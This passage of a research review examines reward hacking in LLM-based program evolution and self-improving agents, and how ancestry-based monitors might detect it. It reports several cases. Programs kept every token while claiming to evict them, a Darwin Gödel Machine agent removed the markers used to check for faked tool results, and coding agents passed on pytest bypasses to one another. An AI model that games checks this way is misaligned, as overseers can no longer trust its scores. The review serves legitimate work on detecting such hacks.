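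Small pools concentrate ancestry much faster. Vesper, a system built by Ishibashi and colleagues, has five islands with at most five programs each and no grid. It picks a parent from the top 20% by score with probability 0.7 and from the rest with probability 0.3. If it ranks programs within each island, the top 20% of a full island is a single program, which is the parent of 70% of the island's children. Two consecutive children then share a parent about 51% of the time, compared with 20% if all five programs were equally likely to be picked. Ancestry would concentrate this way even if the scores were random, because a program with a lucky score keeps it.

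With these settings, the descendants of one program with an inflated score could take over the population. Suppose a program with a hack outscores everything else on its island, all its descendants inherit the hack, and a full island drops its lowest scorer. The program and its descendants would fill the island after about five new programs on average. Every 50 programs, Vesper copies each island's best program to the adjacent islands, so the hack could reach all five islands within two migrations. A real breakthrough that kept its lead would spread just as fast.

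### Two failures in a search for memory-saving programs

When a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a memory called the *KV cache*. Long prompts make the cache very large, so an *eviction policy* discards part of it. Poudel and colleagues used OpenEvolve to search for better policies. Each candidate program scores the tokens and returns a list of those to keep. The evaluator discards the rest and tests a language model with 8 billion parameters on RULER, a benchmark that mostly asks for information hidden in long texts.

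The proxy score was accuracy on a sample of RULER. The true objective was accuracy within a fixed token budget, but the original evaluator never checked whether a program stayed within it.

The first failure appeared in two of four runs with different settings. Their best programs scored 95.6 on the full benchmark while supposedly discarding 88% of the cache. The language model scored 95.7 with its whole cache. This close match made the researchers suspicious, so they inspected the tokens and found that both programs kept all of them. An edit had removed the step that keeps only the highest-scoring tokens.

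The researchers changed the evaluator to reject lists of the wrong length, repaired the two programs and tested them again. One scored 68.2, similar to the scores of several hand-designed policies. The other scored 27.0.

The hack had hidden this difference because a program that keeps every token scores no better for ranking them well. Once a family carries such a hack, selection stops distinguishing its good members from its bad ones. The family's tree then grows much as it would with random scores, so its later shape is weak evidence of its members' quality.

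The second failure came from a longer run with 12 islands. Comments in the seed program marked the scoring formula as the only part open to editing. OpenEvolve didn't enforce this. Its default prompt never mentioned the restriction, and it accepted edits anywhere in the file. The run's leading program changed as follows:

| Iteration | Score on the larger sample | Behavior of the leading program |
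|---|---|---|
| 1073 | 90.7 | Ranked tokens by three useful signals and kept to the budget |
| 1264 | 95.6 | Kept every token |

The first of these programs was a real success that had arrived at the same three signals as the study's best policy, which scored 91.2. The second was a hack that had removed the cutting step from code that was supposed to be locked. As before, the researchers recognized the hack because its score matched the full cache's, and they confirmed it by reading the code.

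The program from iteration 1264 displaced the legitimate program from iteration 1073 as the run's best. It came from a different lineage on an unrelated island, so a monitor that traced the current leader's ancestry would have recorded a jump to another family. That would be weak evidence of a hack, since islands are meant to let separate families overtake each other.

Poudel and colleagues don't report how large the hack's family became. About 12% of the programs generated in this run passed the evaluator's tests and entered the archive. At that rate, about 150 would have entered before iteration 1264 and only 28 in the 236 iterations after it. The later number may have been higher, because children that kept the hack would pass more easily. Even so, a hack can lead a run well before its family makes up most of the archive. The score jumped immediately, but an alarm based on family shares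 would have gone off later, if at all.

The full cache's score worked as a warning because it was a rough ceiling for honest policies. But a program that matches it isn't necessarily a hack, because some honest policies scored slightly higher than the full cache on another benchmark in the same study.

The second failure comes from a single run. The researchers started three runs, each taking up to a week on one processor, and two stalled. One run isn't enough to show how often a hack takes the lead from a legitimate program, or how often another family takes the lead because its program is better. Poudel and colleagues also say they can't tell whether the success at iteration 1073 came from more than a lucky lineage.

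Their other runs do show that agreement between unrelated families can be a good sign. In all 13 runs whose archives they analyzed, some of them incomplete, the programs gave more weight to the three useful signals by the end than at the start. But two runs had also found the same hack independently. When unrelated families converge, the evaluator is probably rewarding something consistently, which could be a good idea or a flaw.

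### Barring flagged programs from becoming parents

Vesper tries to stop hacks from passing to descendants. After the evaluator has scored a program, a separate AI agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Programs it flags as exploits can't become parents.

Ishibashi and colleagues tested this on the standard geometry problem of fitting 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve had reached a sum of about 2.636. Every run had a budget of 40 million tokens, and each row of the table covers two runs. The checking agent always used the smaller model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini.

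| Model writing the programs | Check | Programs per run | Flagged | Highest score | Highest valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | On | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Off | 452 | – | Over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | On | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Off | 110 | – | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

No absurd score survived the check, but the check didn't improve the best valid result. Ishibashi and colleagues write that the stronger model did better with the check on, but their published scores are tied. In another pair of conditions, where the agents could also read records of earlier attempts, the result was slightly worse with the check (2.63110, against 2.63599 without it). The check also uses tokens that could have been used to generate more programs, which may explain the smaller model's lower score.

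This is weak evidence that hacks are harmless to a search. With the stronger model, Vesper matched AlphaEvolve after about 4 million tokens, a tenth of the budget. If a hack took over later, it could have wasted most of the remaining budget without lowering the best valid score, which the search had already found. A better test would use a harder problem or count the useful programs each run produced after its first hack. Ishibashi and colleagues didn't measure how many descendants the hacks had when the check was off.

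The share of programs flagged suggests how often hacks arise. Flagged programs have no children, so unless the check missed some hacks, each new hack came from a parent that was not a hack. The check flagged 7.8% of the stronger model's programs, or about one in 13. If hacks arose at that rate in each of five islands, about four of them would have produced their own hack within the first 100 programs overall.

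When hacks are this common, several families could each contain a different hack and coexist, as with padding in step-by-step search. One family could also take over if its hack scored much higher than the others, which is possible when scores can exceed 10 billion. When an evaluator has an obvious flaw, the shape of the tree may therefore depend mostly on how the hacks' scores compare. A simple score cutoff would be far more reliable here. Ishibashi and colleagues excluded any score above 3 when they reported valid results for the runs without the check.

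### Short winning lineages and dead branches

A hack's family tree is hard to interpret without knowing what ordinary runs look like. Pelleriti and colleagues' EvoTrace dataset provides some of this background. It contains 121 runs of 100 iterations each, covering four search frameworks, five language models and 16 tasks.

The winning lineages were short, with a median of four steps from the seed to the final best program on programming-contest problems and six on math problems. Most of each run's effort went into branches that contributed nothing to that program.

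This sounds like strong selection, but random choice would give similar numbers. If a search picked each parent at random from all earlier programs, the program at iteration n would be an average of

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

steps from the seed. The typical contest run found its best program about halfway through, at iteration 49, where the formula gives 4.5 steps. The typical math run found its best at iteration 75, where it gives 4.9. The real frameworks favor high scorers, and some start from several copies of the seed, so this is only a rough baseline. Still, a short winning lineage surrounded by dead branches is what a search with useless scores would also produce.

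Short lineages also affect the choice of founders. If the winner is only four steps from the seed, the programs present 20 iterations earlier may include its parent, and the tree between those programs and the winner has almost no structure to measure. A monitor for runs like these should set its starting point by counting generations instead of iterations.

Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs from 30 combinations of framework and problem on private contest tests. In the table, "overfit" means that the private score fell from the seed to the final program while the public score rose.

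| Framework | Combinations scored | Both scores rose | Overfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 |

In the remaining 12 cases, the private score didn't change. Pelleriti and colleagues say that two of the four frameworks overfit on at least 30% of their problems, but by their own counts it was three. Six of the nine falls were small, between 1 and 69 rating points, and the other three were more than 200.

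The EvoTrace study doesn't relate overfitting to ancestry, although its data include both parents and scores. An obvious test would check whether the runs that overfit had more concentrated ancestry trees. It would need to compare runs on the same problem, because the problem predicted overfitting better than the framework did. On one problem, three of the four frameworks overfit. With only nine cases of overfitting, the existing data could reveal a very strong relationship but probably not a moderate one.

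EvoTrace also shows why a family of programs can win without being built on the best idea. The researchers took 15 math programs from the middle of a run, kept each program's structure, and adjusted its numerical constants with a standard optimizer. In 13 cases, this matched or beat the best score of the whole run. The family that leads at the end may therefore lead only because the language model happened to tune its constants well.

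Inheritance is also less steady than the ancestry tree suggests. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted, usually only a few iterations before. If legitimate code comes back this often, a lineage that loses a hack could regain it later, so fixing the evaluator is safer than relying on the search to lose the hack.

### Good searches also narrow

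Concentration is limited as a warning because successful searches also tend to narrow, as Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*. They ran 15 language models in the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, including planning short routes, improving prompts, finding equations and packing items into bins. Each run had 30 generations of 10 new candidates, with parents drawn from the top 20% by score.

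The better optimizers made frequent small improvements and gradually concentrated on one region of solutions. The worse ones kept moving between distant regions, with occasional breakthroughs followed by long stretches without progress. How often a model set a new best score explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as its ability to solve the problem without evolution. The average novelty of its candidates explained almost none of the variation, though novel candidates did help when the search was already fairly concentrated.

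Zhang and colleagues tested whether steady refinement causes good results by replacing some candidates with ones from a model worse at refining. Results fell sharply in route planning and bin packing, and less consistently in prompt optimization. The experiment supports refinement as a cause but doesn't isolate the effect of narrowing, since the replacement model could have differed in other ways.

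Zhang and colleagues also judged success by the score that the search selected on, so a model that found and refined an exploit would, in principle, count as a good optimizer. This is of little concern for route planning, where the score is based on the length of a valid route, which is what the designers want to reduce. It matters more for prompt optimization, where the score measures how closely a summary's wording matches a reference. The route-planning results are therefore the best evidence that a search can narrow while succeeding without an exploit.

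Narrowing only helps if the search is in a good region. In one of Poudel and colleagues' runs, the search narrowed around a poor starting point without any hacking. The seed program ranked tokens by five weak signals. After 500 iterations, the best program used three of those five and scored 73.4, well below the 85.1 of a hand-designed policy. Programs in that run could use all the signals that later proved successful, but none did.

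All of Zhang and colleagues' measures concern the candidates' content or behavior, not their ancestry. Measures of content can also disagree with each other. *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (2026) describes searches that settle on one underlying principle while their candidates continue to look different. In its tests on designing molecules, the most common core structure came to account for 66% to 94% of candidates, depending on the language model, while a standard measure of molecular diversity stayed between 0.46 and 0.59. A monitor that compared only surface features could miss this kind of convergence.

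### Beam collapse and reserved places

In *SPLICE*, Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) treat concentrated ancestry as a failure in its own right. Their system evolves prompts instead of programs. At each step, a language model criticizes the current prompts and proposes edits, and the system keeps a small set of the best prompts, called a beam. They call it *beam collapse* when the whole beam comes from a single lineage.

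SPLICE guards against this by reserving places in the beam. It fills most places with the highest scorers, then looks for candidates with different ancestry whose scores are at least a set fraction of the leader's. Its first choice is a candidate from an entirely new lineage, but every prompt descends from the same seed, so in practice it accepts any candidate with a different parent. This is a weak form of diversity, because a beam of four prompts with different parents can still descend from one grandparent.

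The reserved places greatly improved the score on BigBench-Hard, the mix of reasoning tasks also used in the best-of-n experiments. With a beam of four, the score stayed near 0.21 for all 13 steps when no places were reserved, but passed 0.92 by the fourth step when at least one was. The effect was much weaker on other benchmarks, and Acharya and colleagues describe the reserved places as insurance.

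The paper doesn't report how the number of lineages changed during its runs. The scores alone don't show that the failed search had collapsed to one lineage, or that the successful ones hadn't. The failed search also had a low proxy score, so it looks more like premature commitment than reward hacking.

Another of their experiments did produce a form of reward hacking. They added rules to a prompt for rating the sentiment of movie reviews. One rule required the model to escalate any review containing the word "film" or "movie", which applied to 26% of the examples. The search selected on rating accuracy alone, so obeying the rule lowered the score. When the search could edit the rules, its prompts scored about 10 points higher on accuracy than when the rules were frozen, but about 17 points lower on a measure that also counted obedience. Adding an instruction not to edit the rules didn't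 prevent this.

Freezing the text of the rules helped but didn't preserve their effect. Compliance with the escalation rule fell from 96.5% with the seed prompt to 66.8% with the final prompts, because edits elsewhere in the prompt had weakened the rule. Every descendant still contained the rule word for word, so an audit of inherited text would not have detected the problem.

A lineage can also rise through luck alone. In one set of runs on the same reviews, the winning prompts scored 5.9 points higher than the seed on the examples used for selection, but only 0.1 points higher on new ones. Acharya and colleagues conclude that the search had fitted noise in its selection scores. The winning prompts contained no exploit, and only the comparison on new examples showed that almost none of the improvement was real.

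## Self-improving agents: one line of descent with less reward hacking

Program evolution can also modify the code of an AI agent. An agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, the surrounding code that controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and which results to keep. In a self-improvement loop, an agent rewrites a harness, an evaluator scores the new version, and the best version becomes a parent of later ones.

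*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes AIDE², a system from September 2026 that keeps only one parent at a time, so its ancestry is fully concentrated by design. Even so, its agents hacked less as the run went on.

### One parent at a time

AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a fixed budget in dollars. It edits the code repeatedly to raise a public score, then returns one solution of its choice. The outer loop improves the research agent:

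1. A second agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the best one.
2. AIDE² runs the new version on a fixed set of tasks, scores its solutions on private data and averages the scores into a grade.
3. If the grade is the highest so far, the new version becomes the parent of every later proposal. Otherwise its line ends.

Developers at Weco AI had spent two years building the second agent used in the main run, so the research agent wasn't literally rewriting itself. Over eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-built agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites.

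The number of acceptances is weak evidence of improvement. If grades were pure noise, the second agent graded would have a 1/2 chance of being the best so far, the third a 1/3 chance, and so on. Summing these chances from 1/2 through 1/100 gives an average of about 4.2 acceptances, and about one run in nine would have at least seven. Better evidence comes from tasks not used in selection, where the final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four benchmarks.

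### Grading on private scores

The research agent never sees the private scores, so a trick that works only on the public score can't raise its grade. Across the three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that AIDE² rejected had beaten the current best on the public score, so a loop that selected on that score would have made them parents.

The private score is still a proxy, because the outer loop selects on it and the agent proposing rewrites can see it. A flaw in the scoring code could raise both the public and private scores.

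One of the accepted changes was close to reward hacking. A task's private scoring script crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed, and the final agent included a patch that stopped one failure from crashing the whole evaluation. This was a repair, but a patch that hid failed tests could also have raised the grade, and it would have produced the same family tree.

### Hacking along the lineage

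The researchers measured hacking on a type of task that AIDE² hadn't used for selection. Each agent tried to speed up *kernels*, small programs that run on graphics processors, as measured by an isolated speed test. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks and measured the speed again.

They counted a kernel as a hack if it was more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation but either lost over half of that speedup in training or crashed there. For example, a kernel that ran three times as fast in isolation but only 1.2 times as fast in training would count. They tested 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program, averaging speeds over three runs.

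The design comes from *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). In an earlier version of that work, 73.8% of kernel optimizations improved the proxy without producing real gains, so failures of this kind are common.

The table compares three agents from the AIDE² lineage with the human-built one. The last two columns show results on programming contests and machine-learning competitions that AIDE² hadn't used for selection.

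| Agent | Kernel hacks | Contest score | Competition percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% (21 of 38) | 1,536 | 67.8 |
| Version 47 | 39% (15 of 38) | 1,713 | 73.0 |
| Version 85 (final) | 32% (12 of 38) | 1,790 | 72.2 |
| Human-built agent | 39% (15 of 38) | 1,511 | 70.8 |

The fall from 21 hacks to 12 is some evidence of a real reduction, but how strong depends on how many combinations changed in each direction. If nine stopped being hacks and none became hacks, a change that lopsided would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. If 15 stopped and six started, the chance would be about 8%. Combinations that share a kernel would also provide less evidence than independent ones. The final agent beat the human-built agent by only three combinations, which could easily be chance.

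The measurements also cover only one discovered lineage. They show that hacking can fall while ancestry is fully concentrated, but not how often it does. They don't show that concentration helped either, because AIDE² was not compared with a version that kept several parents.

The researchers don't know which rewrites reduced the hacking. One candidate is an instruction in the final agent's prompts reminding the model that private data will decide its score and telling it to prefer robust solutions. The final agent also has a rule meant to avoid solutions that scored high by luck, but this can't explain the change, because the rule never altered which solution the agent chose when the researchers replayed it on the held-out runs.

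Another possible explanation is the change in the agent's own search, which has a separate family tree. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, and in an example from a programming contest, nearly all its solutions descended from one draft. The final agent divided its effort among five strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", and kept several branches active on the same problem. The concentrated outer search thus produced an agent with a less concentrated inner search. This fits the idea that concentration encourages hacking, but the example wasn't a kernel task, and many other parts of the agent had changed too.

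### Similar reuse, different results

*The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods that often return to the same parent. In the first, GEA, introduced in *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), the parents chosen for a round share their records of past tasks and changes. The second, population-centered evolution (PCE), also summarizes how agents across the whole population handled a task. Both methods used the same language models, starting agent and rule for choosing parents.

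Each run produced two agents per round for 10 rounds, or 20 rounds in the third run of each method. The score was the number of programming tasks solved out of 60. The table shows how often each method reused the parent of its best agent.

| Run | Parent's score | Later children from that parent | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEA 1 | 50 | 14 of 16 | 54 |
| GEA 2 | 46 | 4 of 6 | 51 |
| GEA 3 | 44 | 4 of 14 | 55 |
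| PCE 1 | 58 | 4 of 14 | 60 |
| PCE 2 | 42 | 16 of 16 | 59 |
| PCE 3 | 43 | 30 of 36 | 60 |

The first GEA run and the second PCE run both relied heavily on an agent from the second round. The PCE run started from the weaker parent but ended with the better agent. The first PCE run did even better with much less reuse. Yan and colleagues conclude that reuse alone doesn't explain the difference between the methods, and they attribute it to the information that guided each rewrite.

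These shares overstate how concentrated the code was, because Yan and colleagues count an agent as a parent if it supplied either code or records. In each round, both parents supplied records for both children, but each supplied the code for only one. The parent of 14 later children in the first GEA run therefore passed its code directly to seven of them, although others may have inherited it through an intermediate agent.

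The search selected agents using these same scores, so luck inflates the best ones. When Yan and colleagues tested the best agent from each method's first run five more times, PCE averaged 57.6 tasks and GEA 55.2, a smaller gap than the original 60 to 54. On 165 new tasks, PCE solved 160 and GEA solved 149. This confirms that PCE's first run produced a better agent, but that run had little reuse. Only selection scores are available for the PCE runs with heavy reuse.

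The comparison still supports the limited conclusion that similar concentration can accompany quite different performance. It doesn't show whether the amount of reward hacking also differed, because Yan and colleagues didn't measure it.

### When the parent carries an exploit

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a survey from June 2026, gives the opposing argument. An ordinary agent's exploit lasts only as long as that agent, but an exploit written into a self-evolving agent's harness passes to every descendant, and selection then favors the descendants that use it best. Selection also works against safety checks, which take time and block some high-scoring outputs, so a version that loses them can score higher.

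The survey also warns that a safety check might erode gradually, with each version weakening it too little to notice in a comparison with the version's parent. Comparing the same version with an ancestor ten generations back would show that the check is gone, so the survey recommends auditing whole lineages.

There is a good argument that each acceptance matters more in a single line of descent, because when there are several families, an exploit in one leaves the others as alternatives. In AIDE², one bad acceptance affects every later proposal, and its developers acknowledge that a rewrite accepted through noise could derail the search. But descendants inherit improvements, such as an instruction to prefer robust solutions, as reliably as they inherit exploits, so the direction of change depends on what the grade rewards.

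*Harmony Harness* (2026) had a less favorable result when it evolved a harness for writing secure code. The winning version scored 100% on the 30 tasks used in the search, apparently producing working code and blocking every attack. The original harness had a combined score of 46.7. But when the researchers inspected the code the winner had written, they found it wasn't secure. Agents that improve through selection therefore don't always hack less as they improve, as AIDE² did.

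*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) provides some evidence that suspect edits persist. Wang, Zhang and Shao used a language model to audit published runs of several systems for changes that compromised how a system ran, scored, selected or recorded its agents. They then traced the ancestry of the best agents. In two systems with long runs, the final best agents carried several flagged problems, an average of 3.5 in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 5.2 in HyperAgents. Some of these problems had entered in the first ten rounds and lasted until the end, 80 to 100 rounds later.

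These figures don't show that selection favored the problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine averaged 1.18 flagged problems per round, so a lineage could accumulate 3.5 over three typical rewrites.

Not every flagged problem was a reward hack, because Wang and colleagues count missing records and wrongly attributed results whether or not they raised the score. Their auditor also makes mistakes. In a test with planted edits, it found 74.9% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If a clean rewrite contained ten edits as easy to misjudge as those harmless ones, the auditor would flag at least one about 48% of the time.

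### The gamed hallucination measure

One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine is confirmed to have gamed its score. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a system that starts with one coding agent and archives every later version that can still edit code. The system favors parents with high scores and few children, but any agent in the archive can become a parent.

In one experiment, the researchers tried to stop the language model from writing fake tool results. For example, it might write that it had run tests it had never started. The harness added markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was probably imitating a tool result. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

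Each agent worked on three tasks and could score up to two points on each, one for showing no fake tool use and another for then using tools in every call to the model. Over 150 rounds, two agents stood out:

- **Agent 96** averaged 1.67 points. Its lineage had improved the records of tool use and tried several ways of removing fake results. It reduced the problem without gaming the score.
- **Agent 114** averaged a perfect 2 points after only two modifications to the original agent. The second had removed the markers, so the check had nothing to find. The model could still invent tool results.

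Sakana AI, which helped build the system, says in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the recorded lineage made such cases quick to detect. Researchers could compare each agent with its parent and see exactly what had changed. For agent 114, they had only two modifications to check.

Both agents descended from the same original agent, so the concentration of the tree would not have distinguished them. Agent 114 also reached the top score before it could have had any descendants, so an alarm based on family shares would have missed the hack when it first appeared.

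## Hacks that spread or arise without a common ancestor

An alarm based on family shares can miss a hack that becomes common without being inherited. Candidates can copy it from others that aren't their recorded parents, or unrelated candidates can each discover it. Either way, most of a population can be hacking while no family has an unusually large share.

### Copying a hack from a teammate's code

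Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested whether coding agents pick up hacks from each other's work. The tasks were hard programming-contest problems, and the researchers scored each submission with two evaluators:

- **Default evaluator.** It runs the tests with pytest, a standard Python testing tool. Pytest loads the files that the agent submitted, so the agent's code can interfere with the test run.
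- **Strict evaluator.** It runs the solution in a separate process, without pytest, and compares the answers with the expected ones itself.

A *confirmed hack* is a submission that contains one of three known ways of bypassing the tests, passes the default evaluator and fails the strict one. A correct solution with an unnecessary bypass therefore doesn't count. The researchers inspected 400 submissions labeled as hacks and agreed with every label. But the definition leaves out other kinds of cheating, such as a program that stores the expected answers, which passes both evaluators because they use the same test inputs.

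The hacks came from two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Gemma-3-12B. The researchers trained them on about 47,000 synthetic documents about the coding environment, then on ordinary instructions, and finally with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the default evaluator. The documents described the bypasses as misaligned, but both models learned to use them.

Fourteen other models served as targets. Each saw 3, 5 or 10 submissions from one of the source agents, presented as team solutions that had passed the automated grader, and then solved a new problem. The examples came from other problems, so a target could copy a technique but not an answer.

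The table shows how often, in percent, seven of the targets produced confirmed hacks after seeing ten examples. The last column covers only problems where the target's first submission failed. The target then received the error output and could try again for up to eight rounds.

| Target | Qwen source, first attempt | Gemma source, first attempt | Qwen source, later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
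| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 14.7 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 15.6 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 12.1 | 44.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 24.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.3 |

GPT-5.5 almost never hacked on its first attempt, but it hacked on about a quarter of the problems it had failed. The rate was only 3.9% with the Gemma source's examples, so the examples mattered as well as the failures. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Qwen source was more influential because its usual bypass looks like reusable test support, while Gemma's looks unrelated to the task.

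Control experiments used source models that had received only the documents or only the reinforcement learning. First-attempt rates were all zero with reinforcement learning alone and at most 2.1% with the documents alone. The targets therefore rarely used a bypass unless the source had learned to use one. Many targets probably knew the tricks already, so the examples may have worked partly as reminders, or as a sign that the team accepted such code.

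Written plans could also pass on a hack. When the Qwen source wrote a plan and another model wrote the code, Llama 3.3 70B hacked on 16.0% of problems in a single attempt, and Claude Opus 4.7 hacked on 6.4%. Neither hacked when the plans came from an ordinary version of the Qwen model. Llama had never hacked on its first attempt after seeing the Qwen source's code. The source's hacking plans nearly always stated the trick openly, which may have helped models that wouldn't have recognized it in code.

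In the experiment with ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a new program for each of 163 problems. No program was an edit of another, so a parent tree would have up to 163 founders with equal shares. This is the least concentrated ancestry possible, but about 138 of the programs were confirmed hacks.

### Growth after the source has gone

Hu and colleagues also ran chains of six agents that all used the same model. Each agent saw only passing submissions from the agent before it, so the original source influenced later agents only through their predecessors. On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks. The researchers then restricted the chains to problems that the model had solved in at most half of its unaided attempts. On these, hacking persisted in several chains and grew substantially when Gemini 3.1 Pro started from the Gemma source's examples.

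A short calculation shows when a hack should spread. Suppose a small share x of one agent's passing submissions are hacks, and the next agent sees k of them:

1. The next agent sees one hack among its examples with probability about kx.
2. After seeing one, it writes a hack of its own with probability θ. About kxθ of its attempts are therefore hacks.
3. When it sees no hacks, a share u of its attempts pass. We assume that it never hacks without an example.
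4. Hacks therefore make up about kxθ/u of its passing submissions.

The share of hacks is multiplied at each step by

growth factor = kθ/u

and it grows if this factor is above 1. Difficult problems lower u, which leaves fewer honest solutions to dilute the hacks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on the hard problems, with five examples, the estimated factor was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) if the hacked example included comments justifying the bypass. A 2% share of hacks would then grow to about 7% in one step. Without such comments, the factor was below 1. The justifications became more common and more persuasive along the chains, so the later agents' hacks were easier to pass on than the original ones.

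The researchers tested this explanation by mixing in extra solutions that had passed the strict evaluator. They predicted that hacking would stop growing when these made up about 53% of the candidates. Hacking grew with no extra solutions, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. This is good evidence that a shortage of honest solutions helped the hack spread, although it comes from one model and one kind of hack.

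Asking coders to check whether their own solutions were genuine lowered the rate of hacking for every coder tested, but most still produced some hacks. Separate code reviewers blocked most hacks, though most reviewers let more through when the researchers told them that the tests had passed. Even the reviewers that caught nearly every hack rejected some genuine solutions.

Imperfect review can stop a hack from spreading. Review multiplies the hack's growth factor by the reviewer's acceptance rate for hacks divided by its acceptance rate for other passing submissions. To bring a factor of 3.40 below 1, the reviewer must accept hacks less than 29% as often as other passing submissions. The researchers tested review only between planners and coders, so its effect along a chain is a prediction.

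### Separate discoveries with a shared cause

Hacks can also become common without any copying. Hu and colleagues trained four models separately, including the two that became sources, and all four learned to hack. Three mainly used the same bypass, and the fourth mainly used a different one. No model had seen another's solutions, so each found its hack independently.

These origins were only partly independent, because all four models were exposed to the same documents, trained on the same problems and rewarded by the same flawed evaluator. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that seemingly obscure tricks are easy to discover, but much better evidence that a shared cause can produce the same hack in unrelated families.

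*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found a similar pattern in nine models from six developers. Each model attempted 20 hard tasks from large software projects, three times each, in sealed environments that didn't contain the answers. Nearly every model still searched for an existing fix instead of working one out, and 18 of the 20 tasks led to at least one action that the study classified as hacking. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only flagged action was on a task where such a search was reasonable.

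Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked the answers. That would explain why the models tried similar things without being able to see each other's runs, but the study didn't examine their training. It also counted attempts, not successful hacks.

In program evolution, separate families usually share a language model as well as an evaluator. This may explain why two of the four runs in one of Poudel and colleagues' experiments found the same way to keep every token. An archive that preserves many families could still fill with versions of one hack.

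Whether ancestry stays broad depends partly on how often the hack arises. Suppose one hacked family takes over a population over 100 births, half of them to honest parents. If 7.8% of honest parents' children contain a new hack, the rate at which Vesper's check flagged programs, about four more origins should appear during the takeover. If only one child in 1,000 does, the expected number is 0.05, and the takeover will usually have a single origin. Families that start later have less time to grow, so they add less to the effective number of founders than to the actual number.

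### Hard and soft sweeps

Population geneticists face a similar problem when they try to detect natural selection from lost diversity. When a beneficial mutation spreads through a population, they call it a *selective sweep*. Schrider (2023), in *Allelic gene conversion softens selective sweeps*, distinguishes two kinds:

- **Hard sweep.** A single copy of the mutation takes over, so all its carriers descend from one original carrier.
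- **Soft sweep.** Several distinct copies leave descendants, either because the mutation arose repeatedly or because several copies already existed when it became useful.

Unrelated programs might discover the same hack separately, or several families might already contain a harmless quirk that becomes a hack when a change to the evaluator starts rewarding it.

*Soft Sweeps III* points out that the standard model of sweeps assumes a single origin. Soft sweeps reduce diversity less than hard sweeps do, according to *Haplotype and diversity signatures of ultra-soft selective sweeps in HIV-1*, so methods for finding them often look for other patterns. An alarm based on ancestry concentration looks for the loss of diversity that a hard sweep causes, so it is worse at detecting soft sweeps.

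*Q&A*, an introduction to genetic lineages by Masel, Smith and colleagues, distinguishes the history of a mutation from the history of its carriers. If the same mutation occurs twice, it starts two lineages, even though the resulting DNA is identical. In their simulation of 30 individuals over 18 generations, a mutation raised fitness 2.5-fold and had a 2% chance of arising in each generation. Several unrelated lineages acquired it and together spread it through most of the population.

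A useful gene can instead spread from one copy into many families when bacteria pass it directly to unrelated bacteria, which is called *horizontal gene transfer*. *Rethinking evolutionary inference in metagenomic time series* explains that such a gene can sweep through a population without removing diversity from the rest of the genome. It also warns that chance events, such as a population starting from a few founders, can reduce diversity across the whole genome and look like selection.

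Copying a hack between coding agents resembles horizontal gene transfer, while discovering it repeatedly resembles a soft sweep. Both can leave many founders, so telling them apart requires tracing the hack itself.

### From a parent tree to an influence graph

Some systems already record parents as a matter of course. In Google's AlphaEvolve service, each program's entry tracks its pedigree and its links to parent programs, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*. An *influence graph* would also record everything else that could have shaped a candidate:

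- **Examples in the prompt.** OpenEvolve shows the language model "inspiration" programs alongside the parent, as *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) describes.
- **Crossover parents.** In *Code evolution for link prediction in complex networks* (2026), half of the proposals combine three programs. A record with only one parent would miss the other two.
- **Results from other searches.** *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) describes searches that keep separate code archives but publish successful changes to a shared ledger. Summaries from the ledger then appear in the prompts of the other searches.
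- **Memory from earlier runs.** *EvoMem* (2026) saves successful changes, with a record of where they came from, and offers them as advice in later runs. A hack could therefore enter a new run from outside its family tree.

An agent's memory could also let a single discovered hack affect many later attempts. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten word-guessing games in a row, with a hidden way to find the solution. They often needed several games to discover it, and they hacked more often once they had hacked in an earlier game. Part of that increase could arise because some models are more inclined to hack than others.

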